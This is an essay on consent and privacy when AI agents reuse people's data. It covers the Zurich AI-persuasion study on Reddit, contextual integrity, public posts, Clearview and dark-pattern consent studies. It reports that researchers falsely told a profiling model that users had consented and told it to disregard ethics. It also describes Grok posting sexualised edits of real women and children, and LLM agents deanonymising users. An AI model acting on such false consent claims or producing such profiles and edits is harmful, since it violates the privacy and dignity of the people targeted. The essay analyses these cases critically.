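The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that they told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In a Reddit comment quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they added that testing persuasion in realistic scenarios required "an unaware setting". They said that they had checked every comment for harm and that malicious actors could already do the same thing for worse reasons. The university gave the principal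 investigator a formal warning but called the study's insights important and the risks minimal.

The Common Rule's waiver criteria are a useful test of this defence, even though the experiment took place at a Swiss university. The claim of minimal risk is doubtful. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says a low-risk study carries only the risks of daily life, and thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified this one. The manual checks were not reassuring either, since The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

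The forum itself was also at risk. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people. A forum where people go to change their minds depends on that trust, and deleting the comments can't restore it.

The necessity argument is stronger. Paid participants know someone is observing them and may behave differently, so a laboratory experiment cannot fully reproduce a conversation on Reddit. But researchers can hide a good deal from people who have consented. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), every participant gave informed consent and then talked to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar arrangement, in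 which the researchers revealed the persuader's identity at the end.

People can even agree to hear falsehoods. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants on the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. They also gave a corrective debriefing to anyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory before that person left. The Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments similarly covers deception only if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them.

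The Zurich team could have adapted this approach to Reddit by asking moderators to recruit volunteers who would accept undisclosed AI replies at some point in the following months. The volunteers might have been too few, or more suspicious than other users, but the attempt would at least have given the team some evidence that consent was impracticable. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with medical trials that deliberately expose healthy volunteers to disease. Researchers running those trials must verify that no other method would answer the question and document their failed attempts to use one.

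The obvious first step was to ask the moderators. Hurst compares them to school administrators, whose permission a researcher would need before studying the pupils. According to The Decoder, the Zurich team contacted the moderators only after collecting the data, apparently aware that they would have refused. Expecting a refusal does not make asking impractical, because researchers could then waive consent in exactly the cases where people object most.

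The team's results weaken the case for profiling. Personalised replies (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 25 per cent) did only about one percentage point better than generic ones (12 to 23 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers could not have known this in advance, and whether personalisation works was one of their questions. But as Jaidka and Ahmed note, participants in an earlier randomised trial had already debated a personalised model, so the team could have studied the question without involving people who knew nothing about the study.

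After the experiment, the researchers offered to inform the forum. Hurst would also have required them to let people withdraw their data. The researchers decided not to publish after Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

### When someone else says the person agreed

404 Media reported that the researchers falsely told the model profiling the Reddit users that those users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. Like Bolinger's doctor with the mistaken consent form, an agent that believes such a claim does not have consent, though it may have an excuse for acting.

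The doctor had better evidence, though. She had a document and a nurse with no obvious reason to lie. The Zurich model had one sentence from the people who wanted the profiles, followed by an instruction not to worry about ethics or privacy. The task was also an odd fit for the claim, because volunteers who had donated their data could have told the researchers their age and gender. There could be innocent explanations, such as a study of how well models guess, but the mismatch was a reason to ask for more evidence.

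An agent cannot investigate every report of consent, and it usually doesn't need to. If a user says that her sister is happy for a florist to have her address, the agent can reasonably believe her, because the user probably knows and the sister loses little if the user is wrong. A company that wants to clone a stranger's voice should have to provide stronger evidence, such as a record of what the stranger agreed to and when, or a way to contact her. Even in the florist example, the agent should record that the user reported her sister's consent, not that the sister gave it.

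### What carries over to agents

The rule in *Mohr* applies to agents almost unchanged. Permission for one act does not extend to another that serves the same goal, even if the result is good. *O'Brien* also applies, but only when a person's conduct is as close to the act as O'Brien's was when she held out her arm. A user who reads a message her agent has drafted and presses "Send" has done something very similar. Matt Robb's choice of "Allow Always" was not that close, because he made it before any buyer had proposed a visit.

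Standing permissions like Robb's would work better if companies borrowed from broad consent. Robb would have needed to be told what kinds of message Muse might send, including ones containing his address, and warned that he might have refused some of them if asked. Agents should also treat a refusal as seriously as the Common Rule does. If Ana refuses to let an advertising agency clone her voice, the agency's agent should not look for an argument that it never needed her permission. It also should not avoid asking her in the first place because she might refuse.

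The power to waive consent should stay with people who have no stake in the decision. A review board has at least five members, one of them from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in a review except to provide information. An agent usually works for whoever wants the new use. It can check its own plans against the waiver criteria, and a plan that fails is probably a bad one. But passing its own check should not entitle the agent to go ahead.

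Formal disclosure is too much for small errands. Ana doesn't need a page of risks and alternatives before her agent gives a second restaurant her phone number. The emergency exception is too narrow to be much use to most agents, because it exists for threats to life and health. An agent couldn't invoke it just because a buyer may lose interest by morning.

The exemption for publicly available information carries over least to uses outside research, though companies will find it the most tempting. It frees certain researchers from a set of research rules, whether or not the people who posted the information agreed to anything. An insurer assessing Ana's health is not doing research, so it would have to show in some other way that her public posts count as permission for the profile.

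## Is posting in public consent to new uses?

Ana agreed to let strangers read her posts without asking her when she made them public. An insurer that wants a health profile of her can argue that anyone could read the posts, but it wants to copy them into a file, combine them and set a price based on the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity partly to explain why people can object to such uses of information they never hid.

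### How contextual integrity works

Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, so sorting information into public and private cannot explain the difference. People react differently because of where the records go and on what terms. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* uses this example to introduce Nissenbaum's theory, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Each social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship, has its own norms about which flows are appropriate.

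Describing a flow of information takes five parameters. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum 2015) gives the example of someone who applies for a mortgage and signs a waiver letting the bank see her credit report.

1. The sender passes the information on. Here it is the credit bureau.
2. The recipient is the bank.
3. The subject, the person the information is about, is the applicant.
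4. The information type is whatever a credit report contains.
5. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, in this case the applicant's signed waiver.

Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also pass in confidence, in exchange for other information, for money or because a law requires it. Nissenbaum thinks people who define privacy as control over information have mistaken one of these principles for the whole of privacy.

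To test for a breach, one describes the new flow by all five parameters and compares it with the flows that the norms of the original setting allow. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) explains that changing even one parameter makes a different flow, which needs its own justification. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, says that leaving a parameter out makes the analysis inconclusive.

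"Ana's posts are public" is incomplete because it leaves out who wants the posts now and what for. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) make the same complaint about data brokers, who for decades have justified their dossiers by pointing out that the contents came from public records.

### Ana's posts, parameter by parameter

| Parameter | Ana's original post | The newsletter's quotation | The insurer's profile |
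|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | The newsletter's editor | An agent that collects posts for the insurer |
| Recipient | Followers and passing readers | The newsletter's subscribers | The staff and software that assess applications |
| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana, and any relatives whose illnesses she mentions |
| Information type | A remark about living with diabetes | The same remark | A medical history, some of it inferred |
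| Transmission principle | Published for others to read and answer | Quoted under her name, for comment | Gathered without telling her, to decide on cover and price |

The quotation has a new sender and new recipients, but a familiar norm covers it. People who post publicly generally expect that others may repeat a short remark if they attribute it and don't distort it. The answer could change if Ana had posted in a patients' support forum. Such a forum may be open to any reader but still have a rule against quoting members elsewhere, much as the schizophrenia forum on Reddit had a rule about research. An exact quotation also lets anyone with a search engine find Ana's account and everything else on it. The editor's agent therefore has to know where the post came from, which may not be clear from the words alone.

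The insurer's request puts her posts to a very different use from the one she shared them for. It also departs from how insurers ordinarily get health information, which is by asking the applicant or by requesting her medical records with her signature. She then knows what they have asked for, can correct mistakes and can take her business elsewhere. A profile built from her posts gives her none of these protections.

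Under contextual integrity, a flow of information can be appropriate without consent, so an appropriate use is not necessarily one the person consented to. But the norms of a setting are good evidence of what people who post there mean to allow, and Dougherty's account of the scope of consent relies on this kind of evidence.

### Whether an old norm should survive

Breaking a norm is sometimes acceptable. Nissenbaum points out that many welcome uses of technology replaced habits that existed only because older technology was worse. Her theory therefore has a second stage, which compares the old flow of information with the new one in three layers.

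The first layer covers the interests of the people affected. The insurer would have a cheap way to assess its risks and might catch applicants who conceal an illness, so healthier customers might pay less. Ana might pay more or be refused cover, perhaps because of an error she never sees.

The second layer is general moral and political values, including fairness and the distribution of power. Someone who talked about their diabetes online could pay more for insurance than someone with equally severe diabetes who didn't. The insurer would also know a great deal about Ana without her knowing what it had collected.

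The third layer concerns the purpose of the setting. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear that too many people can see their records may avoid diagnosis, which harms others as well. Something similar could happen to online talk about illness. People post for advice and company, and if posting raised their insurance premiums, many would stop. Newly diagnosed patients would then find less help.

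The best argument for the profile is that insurers need to tell high risks from low ones. An insurer that can't may attract mostly customers who know they are ill, and then have to raise everyone's prices. But it can address this by asking questions on the application form, within legal limits. The old norm should survive because it serves the insurer's legitimate purpose with less harm to Ana.

A norm against quoting people outside a forum can be outweighed. If the members of a political forum expected nobody to quote them elsewhere, but a minister used the forum to announce policy, the value of public debate would be a good reason to quote the minister anyway.

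### How harmless posts add up

In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) imagines a father going about his day. One person notices that he is tall, blond and wearing chinos. Another sees him buy three cases of wine. A third overhears him discussing his son with a schoolteacher, and a fourth sees him marching for gay and lesbian rights. None of these observations is necessarily threatening by itself, but someone who had all four, along with his name, might use them against him in a custody dispute.

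Suppose that over four years Ana posts about a change of insulin, new glasses, a missed clinic appointment and her decision to stop driving at night. Each post is unremarkable on its own, but together they suggest that diabetes is damaging her eyesight, which she has never told anyone and may not know. The profile includes this inference, which she never posted, so her posts cannot count as consent to share it.

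Combining a person's posts also merges audiences they keep apart. Nissenbaum quotes the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman on a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but private about her sexuality with her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Her activism in San Francisco is not secret, but colleagues who read a file on her would learn something she had chosen not to tell them.

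People long had some protection because public information about them was tedious to collect. Many American court and driving records were public, but anyone who wanted them had to visit the right office and copy them. Computers removed much of that effort. In 1990, the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM containing facts and inferences about some 120 million people, including their household income and likely purchases. The companies cancelled it after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, though executives insisted it would not have violated anyone's privacy.

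That product relied on structured records, whereas language models can work from ordinary prose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It re-identified users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. The researchers also built a system for matching pseudonymous people across two collections of text. A model extracts details that could help identify someone, a search finds accounts with similar details, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. Someone who wrote about an illness under a pseudonym years ago can no longer assume that the effort of identifying her will deter people.

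Agents also change who gets investigated, because they make it less expensive to read what a person has posted. An insurer that had to pay someone for hours of reading would look into only a few suspicious claims, but it could use agents to check every applicant.

Even a short burst of activity can reveal personal attributes to a language model. For *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson recruited more than 250 people to try a simulated social network, where they could post, comment, like and follow. A language model then inferred personal attributes from what they had done. It was more accurate for people who had interacted more, and its guesses were better with these interactions than with only a profile and a single post. Many participants had described themselves as protective of their data, but the model still profiled them accurately.

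Models do not infer everything correctly, though. In a preliminary test on a hundred labelled Reddit posts, GPT-4o, the model Yu and colleagues chose, got the writer's gender right 76 per cent of the time but the age band only 41 per cent. Newer models are better, but Engelmann and Nissenbaum object more fundamentally to the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". They argue that developers often take a complicated trait and fit it to whatever data they have, however little the data has to do with the trait. A high accuracy score does not fix this. The insurer's model might classify Ana's eyesight as failing when she has moved closer to work and no longer needs to drive. The insurer would then charge her for a complication she doesn't have.

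Checking each step separately can miss the harm that they cause together. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call a privacy harm "compositional" if every step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened without every step, and the whole chain breaches the norms of the original setting with a real effect on the person. In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the diagnosis. The survivor confides in a chatbot with a memory feature and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as higher-risk.

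Three agents could build Ana's profile in a similar way, with one collecting posts, a second summarising them and a third setting a price. Each might reasonably report that it had done nothing unusual. An agent that knows its summary is meant for an insurer should therefore judge the whole plan, not just its own step.

### What people expect when they post

The insurer would have a better case if people who post generally expected this sort of reuse. Most of the available studies are about reusing posts for academic research, a more sympathetic purpose than insurance, and people attach conditions even to that.

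*Public views on research with publicly available data in Switzerland* (Daniore, Sedlakova and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten focus groups with 75 people from the country's German-, French- and Italian-speaking regions. Only 16 had previously heard of research that uses publicly available data, although 61 used social media. The groups discussed real cases, such as studying Twitter posts to gauge opinion on gene editing and using social media to predict a person's health. Participants broadly supported such research if it met high standards and benefited society. They worried about reuse for other purposes, especially profit, which some expected to be private companies' main motive.

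Participants disagreed about who should be responsible for informing people. Some thought users should read a platform's terms and decide for themselves whether to post. Others wanted researchers to explain who would use the data and why, and some wanted a new consent form if a study's aims changed.

For *#BeSeen* (2024), Dekel, Marchant and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged 16 to 24 in Britain about images of self-harm online and the use of social media data for mental health research. They were positive about research for public benefit but raised concerns about consent, and they cared how others used their data even when it was public. They trusted the National Health Service and universities most. The 16 refugees and asylum seekers in the sample were more willing than the others to have their data used.

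These are small qualitative studies, so they can't show what share of the public holds each view. They suggest that people's answers depend on the recipient and the purpose, as contextual integrity would predict. They also weaken any claim that posting implies consent to research, because most of the Swiss participants had not heard of the practice, and Dekel's team had to explain it to the young people before asking for their opinions.

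In an experiment by Yu's team, participants had agreed only to try out a new social network, so the researchers asked for permission again before generating a profile. Afterwards, most participants said they expected to think more carefully about their online activity.

### The case for treating public material as open

Nissenbaum uses the example of walking through town in a red sweater to present what she calls the "knock-down" argument against privacy in public. The argument is that you can't expect people to look away, forget what you wore or keep it to themselves, and a rule that made them do so would restrict their freedom for the sake of a trivial fact. By the same reasoning, Ana made the information public and can't make it private again.

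American courts have endorsed a strong form of this argument. In *United States v. Scott*, a case Nissenbaum discusses, tax investigators reassembled documents that a man had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide and thrown away. The court held that he had accepted this risk, and that investigators may apply human ingenuity and scientific advances to evidence in the public domain. On this view, people can expect less privacy as technology improves.

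Freedom of expression gives the argument a stronger basis. If people could veto every reuse of their public words, a politician could stop reporters from quoting an embarrassing post, and a landlord could stop tenants from comparing his advertisements with the flats. Research would suffer too, because nobody could get consent from everyone who comments on health policy on YouTube, and a study limited to those who replied might badly misrepresent public opinion.

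The open web also depends on copying without permission, because search engines and archives could not work otherwise. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a US appeals court considered a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. The court found that collecting the profiles probably did not break the federal law against hacking. It also warned that large platforms could create information monopolies if they alone decided who may collect public data.

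These arguments are good reasons to allow many uses without consent, but none of them shows that the person consented. The workers on LinkedIn were presumably looking for jobs and contacts, and few would have agreed to let their employer know they might be leaving.

The arguments also apply much better to some uses than to others. A neighbour is free to notice your sweater, but following you every day to record your clothes, companions and destinations is quite different, even if each glance is innocent. Free expression supports quoting Ana, because that contributes to a public conversation, but it gives little support to the insurer's profile, which would stay in a private file and inform only the insurer.

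### Old norms and missing norms

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that critics have accused contextual integrity of favouring existing practice and of giving too little guidance on whose values matter and how to weigh them. The theory's second stage is a fairly good answer to the first criticism, because it exists to let better practices replace worse ones. O'Neill, who extends the theory to technological change in general, likewise argues that it can balance caution with the need for change. Even so, anyone who wants to break a norm must justify doing so, and the norm stays in place while the argument continues. That seems the right default when Ana's medical history is at stake.

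Norms that change too easily may be a bigger problem. A company can go slightly beyond what people are used to, wait for them to accept it and then go a little further. After several years, people expect the practice, so it passes the first test. Nissenbaum argued in 1998 that if privacy norms were only conventions, people would eventually get used to surveillance and have no grounds to object. The norms worth defending must protect something valuable in its own right. People with diabetes would still benefit from being able to talk about it without a financial penalty, even if everyone had come to expect insurers to listen.

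This reply relies more on the second stage, which is the least precise part of the theory. Nissenbaum lists values but gives no formula for combining them, so two careful people could disagree about a less clear case than Ana's.

Some flows have no settled norm, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that it may then be indeterminate whether they are appropriate. People often reason by comparison in such cases, but the choice of comparison can decide the result. Ana might think of her feed as a conversation in a café, a journalist might compare it to the letters page of a newspaper, and the platform might call it a service paid for by advertising. The critic Alexandra Prégent warns against invalid comparisons between contexts and considers the theory unfit for judging disruptive technologies.

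An unsettled norm makes it harder to infer consent, as well as making it hard to say whether a use is wrong. If nobody knows what the norm is, posting fails Bolinger's public-knowledge test.

### Data "manifestly made public"

European law gives limited weight to whether information is public. The GDPR prohibits using especially sensitive data, including data about health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent, and another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Because these exceptions are separate, publishing something does not count as a form of consent.

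The person must have published the information herself, and deliberately. If Ana's cousin mentions Ana's diabetes, Ana has not made it public. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people do not make their interests public merely by visiting a website or using an app. Clicking "like" or "share" counts only if they knowingly chose to make that information accessible to an unlimited number of people, for example through their settings.

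Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested how far the exception reaches. He had not put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile but received advertisements aimed at gay people. In 2019 he mentioned his orientation at a public panel in Vienna while criticising how Facebook handled his data. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether that remark allowed Facebook to use other data about his orientation.

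In *Schrems v. Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Max Schrems might have made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a public panel discussion, and left that for the Austrian court to decide. But the remark did not entitle Facebook to collect other data about his orientation from apps and websites outside the platform and analyse it to personalise advertising. The court also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains to target advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses.

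The first ruling fits Ana's case. Her posts probably make her diabetes public, but not everything else an agent could discover or infer about her health. KC and colleagues note that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health can count as sensitive data. Even for the posts that qualify, the exception lifts only the special prohibition. The insurer would still need one of the GDPR's six ordinary legal grounds, and would have to respect its limits on how much data is used and for what purpose. The same exception comes up when companies train AI models on public posts unless people object, though that practice also depends on whether silence counts as consent.

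### Faces collected from the web

Clearview AI has collected billions of photographs from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into a numerical description, so that a customer, usually a police force, can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that Clearview, like OpenAI, has defended this by saying that it collects only "publicly available" data.

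Someone who posts a wedding photograph wants people to see the wedding. Clearview changes the information type from a picture to a biometric identifier, and the recipient from friends and visitors to the police. Many of the people in the photograph did not post it, so the argument that posting is consent does not apply to them.

Regulators in several European countries have fined Clearview. The Dutch fine, issued in 2024, was €30.5 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the Dutch authority has power over it. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a fine of about £7.5 million because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply, and sent the case back. The same month, Schrems's organisation, noyb, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria.

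So at the start of 2026, the company's European disputes were unresolved and its customers included American police forces. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it had agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. A federal judge approved a further settlement in 2025 that gives people in the database a 23 per cent stake in the company, so they will gain if it does well by selling searches of their faces.

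A Canadian court has tried to distinguish Clearview's use of online material from ordinary copying by search engines. In 2025 an Alberta judge held that the province's consent rules for online material were too broad, because they also covered ordinary search engines and so restricted freedom of expression without justification. But he let stand the regulator's finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable.

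### Editing photographs that other people posted

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the resulting pictures publicly, including some of children. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations. X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

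The women's decision to publish photographs of themselves, in some cases in swimwear, is not evidence that they agreed to these edits. A woman who posts a photograph lets people see how she chose to appear, but the edited version shows something she never did and presents it for others to look at. The edit changes the image's form and purpose, as well as the harm she risks. The agent could see both the request and the photograph, so it did not need a profile of the woman to recognise that she had not agreed.

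Most edits are less serious, and some need no consent. A cartoonist can caricature a prime minister from a press photograph, and few people would object if a friend brightened a group picture before printing it. A general ban on altering other people's photographs would forbid both. But nudity was only part of the insult in the Grok pictures. A woman could also reasonably object to a realistic picture that showed her fully dressed at a rally for a party she despises.

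Meta's feature for putting Instagram users into AI-generated images raised a milder form of the problem. A public account shows that its owner is willing to be seen, but Meta needs further evidence that she is willing to appear in scenes invented by strangers. The obvious candidates are the terms she accepted and the setting she left unchanged.

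## Is accepting terms, or not opting out, consent?

Someone who clicks "I agree" is answering a request, unlike someone who posts publicly, so accepted terms seem like much better evidence of consent than anything in Ana's feed. The strength of that evidence depends on what the person thought she was agreeing to and how easily she could have refused, and researchers have run experiments on both. A setting left unchanged is weaker evidence, because the person may never have noticed that she was being asked.

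### Terms that almost nobody reads

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants could skip its privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option, and 74 per cent did. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Participants spent 51 seconds on them on average, and 93 per cent agreed. Ninety-eight per cent missed the clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that required users to give up their first-born child in exchange for the service.

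Those participants were undergraduates, so *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83 per cent accepted. These participants believed they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, which may have made them less careful. Real customers seem to read even less, though. An earlier study cited in the paper tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that fewer than 0.2 per cent opened the terms.

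The participants who accepted the terms agreed to join NameDrop, but none of the philosophers' accounts of consent implies that they agreed to give up a kidney. They had not decided to do so, and nobody regards joining a social network as a way of offering a kidney.

### How design changes the answer

Cookie banners are useful for studying consent because millions of people see much the same question presented in slightly different ways. Cookies are small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to track people across sites.

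In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One version listed categories of cookie with a box beside each. When the boxes started empty, 0.16 per cent of visitors who submitted a choice accepted every category. When the boxes were already ticked, 84 per cent did. Records from a company that supplies banners to some 2,000 other websites showed a similar gap, from 6 per cent to 99 per cent. The low and high rates can't both measure what visitors wanted, and most people submitted whatever the website had chosen for them.

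People also accept more often when the option to refuse is hidden. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that showed them consent banners as they browsed. Moving "reject all" off the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, and 93 per cent of interactions never went past that page. The team also examined banners on 680 popular websites in the UK. Only 12.6 per cent made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent.

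Two larger experiments had similar results to the study of forty people. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that sent 3,947 people in France to invented online shops. When the buttons were equally prominent, 17 per cent refused cookies or customised their choice, compared with 4 per cent when the option to refuse was hidden on a second page. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment that followed 563 Americans through a week of ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject" button cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, and by 17.8 points on sites that the researchers had told participants to visit.

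Colouring "accept" or putting it first matters much less. Highlighting it had no detectable effect in France and only a small one in the United States. Highlighting "refuse" doubled the share of French participants who refused or customised, from 17 to 34 per cent. In *Dark and Bright Patterns*, an experiment first published in 2021 and reissued as *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), people agreed to 93.8 per cent of requests, and only 4 per cent of participants ever changed their answer when the design changed.

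Many people don't mind cookies, but if people accept them out of habit, even a neutral banner reveals little about what they want. Farronato and colleagues found that 61 per cent accepted everything on a neutral banner during ordinary browsing. But half of the French participants who accepted said they had done so out of habit, and 31 per cent of the French sample said they were not comfortable sharing data in any way. That is nearly twice the share who refused or customised on the neutral banner.

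Cookies are also low stakes for most people. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tried something that would cost money. They told a representative sample of American adults that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and then charged monthly. Strahilevitz (2022), in a presentation also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, gives the details of the three versions:

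- **Plain offer:** participants could accept or decline, and 11 per cent accepted.
- **Mild dark pattern:** the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked the second then had to select a statement such as "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" to get out. Acceptance rose to 26 per cent.
- **Aggressive dark pattern:** people who still declined met up to three more screens with ten-second countdowns, then a prompt asking them to confirm. Acceptance reached 42 per cent.

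If everyone who accepted the plain offer would also have accepted the other two, then only about two in five of the people who accepted the mild version, and one in four of those who accepted the aggressive version, would have accepted the plain offer. The mild version also provoked no more anger than the plain offer, so a lack of complaints does not show that people agreed willingly.

Some people accepted an offer without realising it. In a second experiment with 3,777 people, half were asked "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit ..." A third of those asked answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of the people who answered yes realised that they had accepted.

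### How much a click proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to estimate how likely it is that someone who clicked "accept" on a banner is willing to have their data used. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of people would agree to some use of their data if a company asked them fairly, and that 95 per cent of those people click "accept". On a fair banner, 10 per cent of unwilling people might also click, by mistake or to save time. On a manipulative banner, 80 per cent might. The chance that someone who clicked is willing is the number of willing people who click divided by everyone who clicks, which is about 80 per cent for the fair banner and 34 per cent for the manipulative one.

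| Out of 1,000 people | Fair banner | Manipulative banner |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people who click "accept" (of 300) | 285 | 285 |
| Unwilling people who click "accept" (of 700) | 70 | 560 |
| Everyone who clicks "accept" | 355 | 845 |
| Chance that someone who clicked is willing | 80% | 34% |

The manipulative banner collects more than twice as many acceptances as the fair one, but each is very weak evidence that the person was willing. Before anyone clicked, the chance that a given person was willing was 30 per cent, and an acceptance on the manipulative banner raises it only slightly. Willing people are only about 1.2 times as likely as unwilling people to accept on that banner, compared with 9.5 times as likely on the fair one.

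A refusal is much more reliable than an acceptance. Only 155 people refuse despite the manipulative banner, and 140 of them (90 per cent) are unwilling. An agent that finds both a "yes" and a "no" collected through the same bad design should therefore trust the "no" far more.

The starting figure, the share of people who would agree to a use, also matters and varies with the use. Farronato and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of their participants intended to accept cookies. Far fewer people would let a stranger clone their voice. If only 1 per cent would agree to a use, a click on the same fair banner gives only 9 per cent confidence that the person meant to agree, because mistaken clicks far outnumber genuine ones. An unusual request therefore needs a clearer answer, such as a signature on a page that covers nothing else.

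The calculation measures willingness, but philosophers disagree about whether consent depends on willingness. On Bolinger's view, the 70 unwilling people who clicked on the fair banner did consent, provided that everyone understands what a click means and they could easily have avoided clicking. On the mental-state account, they did not consent, though the company has a good excuse for thinking they did. Neither view supports treating clicks on the manipulative banner as consent, because those clicks are poor evidence of anyone's state of mind and the banner is designed to make clicking hard to avoid.

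### Why courts enforce unread terms

Courts routinely hold people to terms they never read. *Artificial acceptance*, a guide from the British law firm Cripps, says that terms can bind a customer who hasn't read or understood them, as long as the seller gave the customer a fair chance to see them. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* says that American courts likewise look for notice and some act of assent, and that a click can count as a signature.

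Holding people to terms they accepted can have harsh results. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, which Proskauer also describes, a person lost money to a cryptocurrency scam after using a Bitcoin machine. In February 2026 a federal court in Indiana sent the claim against the operator to arbitration because the victim had accepted the terms on the machine's screen. But in another case that Proskauer reports, the court held that a customer's duty to read does not extend to hunting for provisions behind "inconspicuous hyperlinks".

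The general rule makes sense because a seller can't see whether a customer has read the terms, and if unread terms never counted, anyone could escape an inconvenient one by not reading it. Prices and delivery dates would then be hard to rely on. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that customers agree specifically to the few points they have considered, such as the price, and give a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form so long as it contains nothing unreasonable or indecent.

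Blanket assent fairly describes how most people treat small print, and it shows why a contract is a poor substitute for consent to a particular new use. A contract sets out what two parties owe each other, and the law can reasonably make a careless customer bear some losses. But whether someone has consented to a use of her voice or medical history depends on whether she has given up a specific claim. If she never considered that use, her blanket assent covers it only if she would expect to find that sort of thing in the form.

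European data protection law distinguishes accepting terms from giving consent. As Nouwens and colleagues explain, consent under the GDPR must be specific to a purpose and separate from whatever else the person is trying to do. People must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, which is seldom true of a contract. Most terms of service meet none of these requirements, and neither did the data policy that Facebook's researchers relied on for their experiment on users' emotions.

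People can still give real consent on a sign-up page. In *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, a study of mental health forums, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) used non-public data only if users had agreed when they joined to share it for research. They counted that agreement as free only if people could refuse and still use the forum.

### Ticked boxes and manipulative screens

The *Planet49* case concerned a German company's online lottery, whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving the box ticked was not consent. It reasoned that nobody could tell whether visitors had agreed, since they might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. The experiment by Utz and colleagues supports that reasoning, because nearly all the agreement disappeared when visitors had to tick the boxes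 themselves.

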